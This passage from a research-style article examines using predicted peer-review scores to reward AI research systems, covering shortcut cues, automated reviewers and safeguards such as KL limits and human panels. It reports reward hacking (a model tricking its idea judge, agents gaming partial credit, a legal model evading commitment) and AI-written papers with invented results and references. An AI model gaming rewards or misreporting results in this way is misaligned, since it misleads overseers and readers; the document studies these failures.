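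PaperScorer's 77.5% accuracy on preprints is slightly above this ceiling, and its accuracy on preprints in AAAI conference format was close to 90%. The ceiling is a rough estimate from a different conference, but results this good are reason for suspicion. The "rejected" preprints are papers that used a conference's template but never appeared in its proceedings. Some may never have been submitted, so PaperScorer may partly be separating finished papers from abandoned ones.

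### Predicting scores from an abstract

Some predictors use very little of the paper. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, had GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old language model, rate ICLR 2025 submissions from the title and abstract. On 232 papers chosen to cover the whole range of scores, its ratings correlated at 0.42 with the average human score. On all 11,513 scored submissions, whose scores varied less, the correlation was 0.20. A single human reviewer's score correlated at 0.445 with the average of the other reviewers' scores.

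On the full set, none of Huang and Zhou's methods did better than answering "no" every time when predicting which papers would average 6 or more. The abstracts contained some information about the scores, but not enough for a useful decision. In the smaller sample, abstracts did better than language-model summaries of the full papers. This doesn't show that an abstract is better than the full paper, because the summaries lost a lot of detail.

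Other systems also rely on the beginning of a paper. *ReviewGuard* uses the title, the abstract and as much of the opening text as fits alongside its instructions in 2,048 tokens. The reward model in AlphaResearch, an AI research system, uses only abstracts and is 72% accurate.

A model that predicts acceptance well from the abstract alone can't be evaluating the experiments. Its input doesn't show whether the comparisons were fair, how many times the authors ran each test, or whether the improvement in the abstract matches the one in the results table. Two papers with the same abstract must get the same score, even if the results in one are fabricated.

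A model that predicts acceptance from the abstract alone can still be right about the work if the abstract is honest. Its author had seen the experiments, so a reported improvement on nine benchmarks out of ten is real evidence. The abstract also states the question, which matters for significance. Similarly, an editor can often tell from an honest summary that a paper deserves review.

Predicting acceptance from the abstract works only as long as authors are honest. Human authors have reasons to be, since reviewers can compare the abstract with the rest of the paper and colleagues may try to use the method. A system rewarded for the abstract alone lacks these incentives, and it can change "five benchmarks" to "nine" much more easily than it can run four more experiments.

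A model given the full text of a paper may not use it. In an example from *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (2025), a language model gave essentially the same answer about a paper's background and importance whether it had the full text or only the title and abstract. This was a single paper, and an abstract can largely answer that question, so the example is only an illustration.

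### Telling a shortcut from a judgment

Suppose that *f*(*c*, *s*) is the score a model gives to a paper with content *c* and surface *s*, where the surface includes wording, length and layout. A model that judges the research should meet two conditions:

*f*(*c*, new *s*) ≈ *f*(*c*, *s*)

*f*(damaged *c*, *s*) < *f*(*c*, *s*)

The first condition allows some change, because clear writing has value of its own. A developer can test both conditions by editing papers, but not by measuring accuracy on past decisions.

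Konan and colleagues had an AI agent edit 30 accepted ICLR 2026 papers that had low presentation scores and a 45% to 50% chance of acceptance according to PaperScorer's text model. The agent worked on one section at a time, in up to four rounds, and couldn't change any numerical results. The edits raised the predicted chance by about 4 to 6 percentage points, depending on the section. That is enough to move many of these papers past 50%, but not to the 70% that Konan and colleagues treat as high confidence. The gains are the largest seen over the four rounds, so luck probably inflates them. *PaperScorer* also contradicts itself on whether the agent saw the scores between rounds. If it did, it could have been optimising against the model.

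Language models that write full reviews have a similar weakness. Baumann and colleagues found that rewriting 60 papers without adding new science raised their AI review scores by 0.45 points on average. *Style over Substance?* (2026) describes a more precise test, in which a model rewrites the same paper several times, changing one linguistic dimension at a time. The automated reviewer scores soundness, evidence and clarity separately, so the test can show whether a change in wording affects more than the clarity score.

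Average results can hide a model's sensitivity to superficial features. *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation* (2026) reports on edits that made only the abstract more persuasive. Automated reviewers seemed to penalise these edits on average, but papers with low initial scores were more susceptible to them. If an AI system writes mostly weak drafts, most of its papers would fall into this low-scoring group.

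The second condition calls for edits that damage a paper's content but leave its style alone. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), one such edit changed a result from 0.907 to 0.807, and another turned a limited claim into a claim to beat all existing models. *PaperAnchor* (2026) reports that planting five wrong numbers in a paper lowered its score from language-model reviewers by less than 3.5 points out of 100, even though the reviews quoted the wrong numbers. Deleting the five numbers lowered the score slightly less. Even *ProReviewer*, which moves around the paper to check claims against evidence, found only 27% of the logical errors in one benchmark, compared with 21% for the best alternative.

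A simpler test is to remove part of the input. Konan and colleagues compressed all of a paper's pages into one image, which cut the share of text that the underlying model could read from about 80% to 30%. A version of PaperScorer trained on these images was still 66.1% accurate on ICLR papers, only 2.2 points below the original. A model can therefore reach this accuracy without reading the text closely. The second model may have learned to use different cues, however, so the result doesn't prove that the original ignores the text.

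Testing a model on later years and other venues can reveal temporary cues. PaperScorer's image model, trained on papers up to 2025, was 68.1% accurate for 2025 and 62.6% for 2026. When trained on preprints and tested on ICLR papers, it was 60.7% accurate, about the same as counting features. When trained on ICLR papers and tested on preprints, it recognised only half of the accepted preprints, and changing the acceptance threshold didn't help.

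A drop like this can happen even if a model doesn't rely on superficial features. ICLR 2026 reset its scores to their pre-discussion values, and the gap between the average scores of accepted and rejected papers was the smallest of the six years that Konan and colleagues examined. Good results in new settings don't prove that a model can judge research either, because some shortcuts work across settings. Length had almost the same weight for ICLR papers as for preprints, so a model that relied on length would do reasonably well on both.

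A predictor can also gain accuracy by learning which topics are out of favour. In *PaperScorer*'s simple model, terms from graph learning and from federated learning (training across many separate devices) were associated with lower odds of acceptance at ICLR. To remove this cue, a developer can pair each accepted paper with a rejected one on the same topic and have the predictor pick which was accepted. A predictor that does better than chance on these pairs must be using something other than topic, although that could still be length or polish unless the pairs match on those too.

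### Papers written to raise the score

These tests matter more for a reward model than for a model that only sorts human submissions. Suppose 70% of accepted papers and 40% of rejected ones have an appendix. A model that predicts acceptance for every paper with an appendix is right about 70% of the accepted papers and 60% of the rejected ones, so it is 65% accurate on an equal mix. Now suppose a second model predicts acceptance when it recognises a properly controlled experiment, and the same percentages of accepted and rejected papers have one. It is also 65% accurate, and both models would be equally accurate on new human papers of the same kind.

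A system trying to raise its score can get every draft past the first model by adding an appendix, without improving the research. To satisfy the second, it has to run a controlled experiment, provided that the model can distinguish a real experiment from a description of one. Both models are still 65% accurate on human papers, because those papers haven't changed.

An appendix predicts acceptance among human papers partly because authors usually need extra results to fill one. Held-out human papers come from authors with the same habits and constraints, so the connection holds in the test data too. But a language model can fill an appendix without extra results. Training the model on predicted acceptance also favours drafts that combine many superficial features. These combinations may be rare among human papers, so a predictor's accuracy on ordinary papers is weak evidence of its accuracy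 on these drafts.

In an early example, Jia-Bin Huang trained a second network to turn images of "bad" papers into "good" ones. It added a figure to the first page, filled the empty space on the last page and made the figures more colourful. These are sensible changes for an author with a finished study, but the network made them with no underlying research.

Predictors like PaperScorer can still be useful for papers that weren't written to raise their predicted scores. When Konan and colleagues gave an AI reviewer PaperScorer's predictions for 500 ICLR papers, the accuracy of its decisions rose from 63.0% to 70.6%. In a small sample from ICLR 2025, the predicted chance of acceptance also correlated with later citations about as strongly as the human scores did, at about 0.25 for both. Neither result would necessarily hold for papers written to raise PaperScorer's score.

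A model can do well on held-out human-written papers and still overrate AI-generated ones. CycleReviewer predicted decisions on new human-written papers almost as well as individual reviewers did, but its overestimate of CycleResearcher's papers became clear only when experts read them.

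## What systems selected or trained on review scores produce

If reviewers check so little of a paper, a system optimized for their scores might learn to write well and promise a lot without doing better research. To test this properly, a developer would train one copy of a system on review scores and another on something else, then have experts judge papers from both blind, with access to the code. No published study appears to have done this. CycleResearcher's developers trained it on review scores, but their human graders saw no papers from a copy without that training.

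The studies below show that reviewers can overrate untested ideas and that automated scores can be much higher than human ones. The claim that training on review scores replaces substance with polish is still an inference, based partly on the mathematics of selection.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

The best human evidence comes from a study that followed research ideas until someone carried them out. The ideas came from an earlier experiment, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), in which 49 researchers each proposed a new way of prompting language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote competing proposals on the same topics, and 79 researchers scored both kinds without knowing their source.

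Claude produced 4,000 rough ideas per topic, and about 5% remained after near-duplicates were removed. It then compared the remaining ideas in pairs over five rounds, and those with the most wins went forward. Nobody had trained Claude on review scores to write or rank the ideas. The researchers used reviews only to choose the ranking model. Given an accepted and a rejected ICLR 2024 submission, Claude picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time, more often than the two other models they tried.

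Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out these ideas. Each researcher chose preferred topics and received a random idea from them, without learning whether it came from Claude or a person. Claude produced 24 of the ideas and people produced 19. The researchers had three months and could change experimental details but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours, and each submitted code and a short paper. 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, wrote 181 reviews, spending a little under an hour on each review.

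| Average score, out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The overall score fell by 1.98 points for AI ideas and 0.63 for human ones, a statistically significant difference. Human ideas ended at 3.97 and AI ideas at 3.41, but that gap is not significant when each idea counts once. It is significant when each review counts separately, but reviews of the same project aren't independent, so the first test is safer. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not whether they ended up worse.

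Luck in the first round of scores is an unlikely explanation, because Si and colleagues assigned the ideas at random rather than by score. Poor execution doesn't explain much either, because reviewers rated the two groups of projects almost equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea, although the people with AI ideas spent about 19 fewer hours on them.

Fluent prose can't explain much of the AI ideas' early lead, because a language model had rewritten every proposal in the same style. In a small test, experts did no better than chance at identifying the proposals that came from a person. The AI proposals were about 30% longer, though, and the extra detail may have contributed to their lead.

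Reviewers seem to have given the AI ideas credit for results that didn't exist yet. Before the experiments, one wrote that a proposal would deserve acceptance at any conference, "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Afterwards, reviewers could see weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. Some AI proposals also involved more work than anyone could finish in three months. One called for native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers, and a reviewer singled out that plan for praise. The researcher who carried out the proposal had to use an automated judge instead, and a later reviewer counted the lack of human ratings as a weakness. Researchers replaced human evaluation with automated judging in six AI ideas and no human ones, but leaving out all six didn't change the main result.

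This looks like a kind of salesmanship, and it appeared without any training on scores. It is a reason for caution about rewards based on research plans, like those of LDC and the rubric-trained co-scientist. Scores before execution mostly correlated only weakly with scores afterwards, and for AI ideas the correlation for excitement was moderately negative. Training a system to make its proposals more exciting would therefore have been a poor way to get projects that worked. But the evidence covers only 43 projects on prompting, and the AI ideas came from a 2024 model.

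Automated judges of untested ideas may be no better. *HindSight* (2026) compares a language model's ratings of AI-generated ideas with how well the ideas matched research that people later did. The correlation was −0.29 for novelty, −0.22 for impact and 0.25 for feasibility. An original idea is less likely to match other people's work, which partly explains the negative correlation for novelty but explains the one for impact less well. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) compares ideas that researchers had carried out with untested rewrites of them. A judge that read only the final text preferred the rewrite in 10 of 26 pairs, where guessing would give about 13.

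### Choosing and revising papers with an automated reviewer

Picking the highest-scoring paper can mean picking one with more false claims. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from a published paper and its code, tries changes until one beats the original, and writes up the result. The system produced six papers from each of three originals. For each original, a researcher who knew it well read the six papers, their results and their code, and picked the best.

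An automated reviewer, DeepReviewer, gave all 18 papers an average score of 5.30 and the three human picks an average of 5.75, so its scores broadly matched the human choices. For one original, though, the pick scored 6 while two other papers scored 6.25 and 6.50. Miyai and colleagues read those two and found more invented numbers and unsupported claims than in the pick. Selecting the highest-scoring of the six papers would have kept the one that scored 6.50. This evidence is limited because it rests on two papers, and the people who read them already knew the scores.

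DeepReviewer gave six published CycleResearcher papers an average score of 3.92, while CycleResearcher's own reward model gave its ordinary drafts 5.36. DeepReviewer scored the six papers 2.25 out of 4 for both presentation and soundness. If training had mostly improved the writing, the presentation score would probably be higher than the soundness score.

Revision is a better test than selection, because the system can adapt to the reviewer's feedback. *AppliedScientist* started from 30 ICLR papers, 25 of them rejected, and had its system revise each one five times. For each paper's best revision, the score from the reviewer that guided the system was on average 1.16 points higher than for the original, and the score from Jiang and Ng's online reviewing tool, whose reviews the system never saw, was 0.65 points higher. A little over half of the gain carried over to an outside reviewer. Counting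 only the best revisions inflates both numbers.

The improvement was in the research as well as the writing. AppliedScientist resolved 128 of 150 criticisms of a paper's execution. Some of these concerned unclear writing, but others called for new comparisons or stronger evidence, which the system got by running experiments. It resolved only 2 of 18 criticisms of the underlying idea, mostly because its developers had told it to keep each paper's central contribution and to record a criticism as unresolved if answering it would mean changing that contribution.

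No person scored the revised papers, so nobody knows how many of these gains a human expert would confirm. Even so, a system that can run code can respond to a reviewer's request for another comparison by running it, whereas CycleResearcher could only make up the results.

Training gives a system many more chances to benefit from a judge's mistakes. In *Debate as Reward* (2026), a model learned to propose research ideas and earned a reward when an automated judge decided that its idea matched the abstract of a real ICLR paper. The developers found numerous forms of reward hacking, in which the model earned the reward without doing the task. In one, the judge generated its own idea, compared that with the abstract, found a match and gave full marks. The developers responded by rewriting the judge's instructions and having several models deliberate. The reward was based on matching an abstract,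 not on a review score, so the example shows only how easily training against an automated judge can go wrong.

### Well-written papers with low soundness scores

An automated reviewer can also give a well-written paper a bad score. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) had five AI research systems write 15 papers each about problems in computer systems, such as cutting the cost of moving data between cloud servers. ScholarPeer, an automated reviewer that can search the literature, scored all 75. Meng and colleagues also audited the papers by rerunning the code to check each paper's reported score, having a language model compare the method section with the code, and looking up every reference.

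| System | Clarity (of 4) | Soundness (of 4) | Overall (of 10) | Reported score confirmed | Method matches code | Invented references |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoResearchClaw | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 | 3 of 196 |
| AI Scientist, 2025 version | 3.1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 | 0 of 159 |
| DeepScientist | 3.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 | 42 of 201 |
| AI-Researcher | 3.1 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 | 21 of 222 |
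| ScientistOne | 3.0 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 | 0 of 337 |

Every system scored higher for clarity than for soundness, and ScholarPeer would have accepted only 9 of the 75 papers. Four of the systems had nearly the same clarity score but very different overall scores, so clear writing was not enough to earn a high one. Overall scores rose with the share of papers whose method matched the code, if we exclude the AI Scientist, whose design didn't suit that check. With so few systems, this pattern could be a coincidence. Invented references don't seem to have lowered DeepScientist's scores.

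ScholarPeer may also have penalised overselling. ScientistOne's three papers on one of the problems scored 1, 3 and 8. According to Meng and colleagues, the rejected papers made exaggerated claims such as "near-optimal", while the accepted ones described the same kind of data more carefully. Other kinds of overselling cannot be seen in the text. One AI Scientist paper reported a score of 25.39 for a solution that scored 22.79, because it took the higher number from a different experiment.

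The same data allow a small test of selection. When Meng and colleagues counted only the strongest of each system's three papers per problem, the average clarity score across the five systems rose by 0.36 points and the average soundness score by 0.26. Selection seems to have favoured both, clarity slightly more than soundness, though luck inflates both figures.

This evidence calls for caution because several of ScientistOne's developers also helped build ScholarPeer, and both the reviewer and all five writing systems ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nobody had trained the five systems to raise ScholarPeer's scores, so the low soundness scores show how it treats ordinary AI papers. It might be less reliable against a system trained on its scores. Liu and colleagues note that rewriting papers without adding new science has raised their automated review scores.

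### 253 papers at Agents4Science

Agents4Science, a conference held online in October 2025, used automated scores to decide which papers a human expert would read. Every paper had an AI system as its main author, though people could contribute. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 score 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. They had first adjusted the models' instructions so that the scores matched human scores for past ICLR papers as closely as possible. A human expert, who didn't see the automated reviews, then reviewed each of the 79 papers that averaged at least 4.0. The organisers used both sets of reviews to choose the 48 papers they accepted.

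| Reviewer | Average score, 253 papers | Average distance from the expert's score, 79 papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The last figure roughly indicates how the experts scored the papers. Gemini couldn't score a paper above 6, so if its score was nearly always higher than the experts', their average was at most about 3.3. The three models had given each of these papers an average of 4.0 or more. Some of that drop was to be expected, because the organisers had chosen the papers for their high automated scores.

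Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", but the human expert suspected that the experiments were unfinished or that the paper showed only the positive results. The models also caught real errors, including a statistic that differed between the text and a table. Jr. AI Scientist's submissions were not accepted. Their automated reviews praised the clear presentation and comprehensive ablation studies (tests that remove or vary parts of a method). They criticised the small improvements, modest novelty and insufficient experiments, which compared the new method only with the original one.

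Bianchi and colleagues don't give a correlation between the automated and human scores, and no expert read the other 174 papers, so the screening may have discarded work an expert would have preferred. We also don't know how many authors had used automated reviews to improve their papers, so the conference is better evidence about selection by score than about training.

### Attempts graded by the authors of the original study

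In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS 2026 submissions and gave each to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data meets data unlike its training data. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's attempt on the conference's scales. These graders had spent months on the question, while most human reviewers have thought about a paper's question for a few hours.

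| Score | Personas | Tabular data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality (of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (of 6) | 2 | 1 |

Both papers were clear rejections. The agents had done the engineering without help and started from hypotheses much like the original authors', but they dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. Clarity scores were as low as the others, even though Kirgis and colleagues had stepped in to ask for a more readable version.

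Each agent could send its draft to a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. In more than a dozen reviews, that copy never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but they didn't rethink the research. One of the last reviews criticized a 40-line block of text that "argues with hypothetical reviewers". Writing for reviewers had made the paper defensive rather than promotional. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to get a better verdict. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the results were negative.

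Jiang and Ng's tool, by contrast, recommended acceptance all four times the agents used it, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. The 0.65-point gain in *AppliedScientist* is less reassuring as a result, because the same tool was the outside reviewer there. The stricter reviews are little evidence that those reviewers judge papers accurately, since both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right.

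Two papers are too few to settle much, and the graders had their own preferred approach to the question and knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, though. The agents also only read the reviews and decided for themselves how to respond, whereas training would reinforce whatever changes improved the verdict over thousands of attempts. An agent's honesty about negative results might not last if it kept lowering the score.

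### A model in which authors and reviewers adapt to each other

Liu and colleagues use evolutionary game theory to model what happens when a whole research community adapts to review scores. In their model, people gradually switch to whichever strategy currently works better. As before, authors either aim for acceptance or explore, and reviewers either assess papers carefully or rely on easily checked signals. Let *x* be the share of authors who aim for acceptance and *y* the share of reviews that rely on these signals.

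The author's advantage from aiming for acceptance, *A*(*y*), again combines the cost saved with the difference in the chance of acceptance. A reviewer who relies on cheap signals gains, compared with a careful one,

*R*(*x*) = *t* · (*L* + *ℓ* · *x*) − *q*

Here *t* is the effort saved per unit of workload, *L* is the workload when every author explores, and *ℓ* is the extra workload when every author aims for acceptance instead. The last term, *q*, is what a superficial reviewer gives up, such as the satisfaction of getting a decision right. The shares then change at the rates

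change in *x* = *x* · (1 − *x*) · *A*(*y*)

change in *y* = ρ · *y* · (1 − *y*) · *R*(*x*)

where ρ sets how fast reviewers adapt relative to authors.

In the main example, *A*(*y*) = −0.1 + 0.4*y* and *R*(*x*) = −0.2 + 0.4*x*. Authors do better by aiming for acceptance when more than a quarter of reviews are superficial, and reviewers do better by reviewing superficially when more than half of authors aim for acceptance. If both shares start below these thresholds, both strategies become less common until all authors explore and all reviewers are careful. If both start above, the strategies spread until all authors aim for acceptance and all reviews are superficial. In either outcome, no individual benefits from changing strategy alone. In the second, for example, an author who explores gets fewer papers accepted, and a reviewer who is careful has to work harder because there are so many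 papers.

If one share starts above its threshold and the other below, the result depends on which group adapts faster. Of the 1,681 starting points Liu and colleagues tried, 462 led to the careful outcome when reviewers adapted at a quarter of the authors' speed, and 642 did when reviewers adapted four times as fast.

In the example, authors get 65% of their papers accepted in both outcomes, so a count of publications would show no difference. Liu and colleagues assume that an accepted paper is worth 1 if it is exploratory and 0.6 if it aimed for acceptance, which makes the scientific value per submission 0.65 in one outcome and 0.39 in the other. If the second kind of paper were worth 1.2, the supposedly bad outcome would be the better one, at 0.78. The loss to science is therefore an assumption of the model, and the equations only show how it could persist.

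Faster writing can remove the good outcome. When all reviews are careful, an exploratory paper gives its author an average net payoff of 0.45, and a paper aimed at acceptance gives 0.35. An author who can write two papers aimed at acceptance in the time one exploratory paper takes gets 0.70, so exploration is no longer the better choice, even with perfect reviewers. This seems the most relevant part of the model for AI research systems, which can write papers far faster than people.

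Liu and colleagues did not fit any of these numbers to data. The tests of automated reviewers lend some support to the idea that superficial review favours papers written for acceptance. The other half of the loop, in which more such papers lead reviewers to check less, is an assumption. When their simulations left it out, the community returned to careful review from both starting points they tried. Better tools for checking claims could weaken that half of the loop, because *ℓ* would be zero or negative if papers became easier to verify as fast as they became easier to write.

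## Ways to keep review scores in the reward and limit the damage

CycleResearcher's reward was only a predicted review score, so a draft with invented results could get as high a reward as one with real results. Several other designs give review scores a smaller role or combine them with information that reviewers didn't have.

### A filter before running the code

*AlphaResearch* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for better solutions to mathematical problems, such as packing 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. At each step, a language model (o4-mini) proposes an idea for improving an earlier attempt. A reward model predicts the idea's review score, and the system drops the idea if the score is 5.5 or lower. Otherwise o4-mini writes a program, and the system runs it, checks that the circles fit without overlapping and adds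 up the radii. That sum alone decides which solution is best, so an idea with a predicted score of 9 has no advantage over one with a 6.

Yu and colleagues trained the reward model on the abstracts and average scores in 24,445 ICLR records from 2017 to 2024. They then tested how well it predicted which of 100 ICLR 2025 papers had averaged above 5.5. It was right 72% of the time, compared with 65% for three human researchers and 53% for GPT-5. With 100 papers, the margin of error is about 9 points either way, so the lead over people could be luck. In practice, the model filtered AI-written ideas about geometry, though it was trained on human abstracts about machine learning.

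In the first 400 steps of circle packing, the filter rejected 151 ideas. Of these, 108 led to programs that failed and 43 to programs that ran. Yu and colleagues count the 108 as correct rejections, which gives an accuracy of 71.5%, and take this as evidence that the reward model works on new ideas. But most ideas for this problem failed anyway. Yu and colleagues put the success rate of the ideas that the system did test at 28.9%, and 43 out of 151 is 28.5%. Rejecting ideas at random would have looked just as accurate. On these figures, the filter saved 38% of the program runs and lost about 37% of the working programs. (Their wording leaves some doubt. If the 28.9% is a share of all proposed ideas, about 46% of the tested ones ran, and the filter did help.)

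Whether a program runs is also a poor test of an idea. A good idea can fail because of a coding mistake, and a program that runs may be no better than the previous one. The harm from the 43 wrong rejections depends on how good those solutions were, but Yu and colleagues report only that they ran. Since later attempts build on earlier ones, losing one exceptional idea could matter more than losing 42 ordinary ones. Testing a circle packing takes little computing, so the filter could not save much. It would save more where each experiment takes days, but then the developer would rarely find out what the rejected ideas could have achieved.

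AlphaResearch narrowly beat the best human results on two of eight problems, both of them circle packing (2.636 against 2.634 for 26 circles, and 2.939 against 2.936 for 32). It fell short on four. On the other two, it started from a solution that equalled the human record and didn't improve on it. Yu and colleagues also compared its progress with that of two other systems on four problems. It did better than OpenEvolve, which has no filter, on all four, and better than ShinkaEvolve, which filters out ideas too similar to earlier ones, on three. The comparison is encouraging for the system as a whole, but it doesn't show that the review filter helped, because the three systems also generate ideas differently.

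The most useful part of the design is probably the second stage, where the program's result replaces the reviewer's opinion. Most research papers have no such test, although an audit of the logs and code could partly substitute for one.

### All-or-nothing rewards for ideas

*Debate as Reward* settled on a very strict reward after its model learned to trick the judge. An idea earns 1 if the judge decides that it matches the idea in the accepted paper behind the research question, and 0 if not. Review scores affect only the choice of papers, which was limited to roughly the top-scoring half.

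Better wording increases this reward only if it changes the verdict. Partial credit is easier to exploit. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a search agent that received partial credit for answers that overlapped with the right one. Its reward stayed at 0.50 while its share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

*Debate as Reward* tested its judge on 177 ideas that seven experts had labelled. When the first version gave a reward, it was right 85% of the time. In the final version, two models analyse the idea and a third decides. Every reward this version gave was correct, but it missed 70% of the real matches. If half of the 177 ideas were real matches, it gave only about 27 rewards, and a judge whose rewards are wrong 10% of the time could get 27 right by chance. The paper also used the same 177 ideas to choose among more than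 fifty sets of instructions, so the judge would probably do worse on new ideas.

A strict judge also gives the model less to learn from, because the model learns nothing from a question if all its ideas for that question earn zero. A floor that every draft fails has the same effect. Suppose the model writes eight ideas per question and 10% of its ideas are real matches. A perfect judge would give all eight ideas a zero on 43% of questions, but a judge that misses 70% of the matches would do so on 78%. *What Broke & Why* describes moving to a continuous reward as trading "a failure of signal for a risk of gaming".

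Experts then scored ideas for 30 open questions from PhD students, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Criterion | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 2.83 | 3.43 |
| Effectiveness | 2.93 | 3.38 |
| Feasibility | 3.29 | 3.13 |

Nobody carried out the ideas, and some of the gain in novelty may come from selection rather than training. The trained model wrote ten ideas per question and picked the one it considered most novel, while the untrained model had no such choice.

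This reward still reflects the reviewers' shared taste, because the right answer is always an idea they liked. A better idea than the published one gets no reward. The developers acknowledge that their reward may favour proposals that resemble well-known work. Minimum scores on separate criteria and checklist rewards are less extreme ways to limit how much polish can raise the reward, and they don't require a published answer.

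### Limits on how far training can go

A developer can also keep an imperfect reward and restrict how much the system changes in pursuit of it. The usual method is to maximise

average reward − β · *D*

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the original. A larger β keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. In best-of-*n* selection, the number of drafts sets the limit, since *D* can't exceed log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. This is 0.64 for four drafts and 3.6 for 100.

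Such a limit makes sense if true quality rises before it falls, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. But *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "last-resort hedge", because it limits the damage without correcting the reward. If reviewers overvalue long papers, the system still learns to write longer ones, but more slowly.

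A small change in the model can also do a lot of harm. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model that learned to avoid committing to an answer. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, its reward rose while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The divergence grew only from 0.0009 to 0.0073. A divergence limit loose enough to allow ordinary training would probably not have prevented this.

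*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares several versions of the limit. Gradually weakening the penalty worked better than keeping it fixed, and periodically resetting the reference point to the current model worked better still. If the reward is biased, though, repeated resets could let the system drift a long way in small steps. To set any of these limits well, a developer has to know when true quality starts to fall, which they can't tell from the reward.

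### Fresh human reviewers

Developers therefore need to keep some judgments out of training. In *Rubric Dropout*, a model trained on medical questions kept improving according to its training judge, whose score eventually reached 72%. A stronger judge's score on a different set of questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points. A developer who checked the second score every 100 steps could have stopped training soon after it peaked.

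For research papers, people should provide at least part of this check. Baumann and colleagues found that automated reviewers agreed with each other much more than with humans, so a second automated reviewer may miss the same problems as the first. The evaluation-only reviews in *AppliedScientist* also came from AI, so they can show that the system has adapted to one reviewer's quirks, but not that it has adapted to preferences all AI reviewers share.

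A human panel can detect a large drop in paper quality with a reasonable number of reviews, but detecting a small drop takes many more. Suppose three people review each of 30 papers from an early version of a system and 30 from a later one, for a total of 180 reviews. If scores vary as they did at NeurIPS 2014, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.34 points, and the panel would have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of one point. Detecting a half-point drop with the same reliability would take about 720 reviews.

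The panel should not know which model version wrote a paper, and it should have the code and logs so it can catch problems that aren't visible in the text. It could also score some plans before the results exist, as in a registered report. Even so, a panel drawn from the same community as the reviewers will share their tastes, so its scores can show that the reward model has drifted from reviewers' judgment but not that their judgment is wrong.

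A developer could also retrain the reward model on the panel's scores. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, repeated retraining on fresh human feedback slows overoptimisation, but helps less each time. Reviews used for training can no longer serve as an independent check, so the developer needs a new panel for the next round.

### Authors' rankings of their own papers

Authors know things about their work that reviewers don't. They also have every reason to exaggerate, but someone who must rank several of their own papers can't put them all first. Weijie Su proposed a method that uses such rankings to correct noisy review scores, called the isotonic mechanism. Let *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ be the average review scores of an author's papers. The method finds the adjusted scores *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ that make

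(*y*₁ − *r*₁)² + … + (*y*ₙ − *r*ₙ)²

as small as possible without contradicting the author's ranking. Suppose that four papers score 8, 7, 4 and 3, and the author thinks the third is better than the second. The adjusted scores are then 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3. Where the author and the reviewers disagree about the order, the method averages the scores.

In *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used 1,342 authors' rankings of 2,592 submissions to adjust review scores. They picked one review of each paper at random and measured how well its score predicted the average score of the other reviews. Adjusting the score reduced the squared error by 19% to 23%, depending on how they combined co-authors' rankings.

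Some of this gain comes from averaging rather than from what authors know, because averaging two noisy scores often reduces error even if the ranking is random. If 30% of the variance in a single score is common to all reviewers, roughly as the NeurIPS experiments suggest, a random ranking of two unrelated papers would reduce the measured error by nearly 10%. The figures in *Rejoinder* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) show an actual reduction of 15% for authors with two papers, so averaging may account for more than half of the benefit for these authors.

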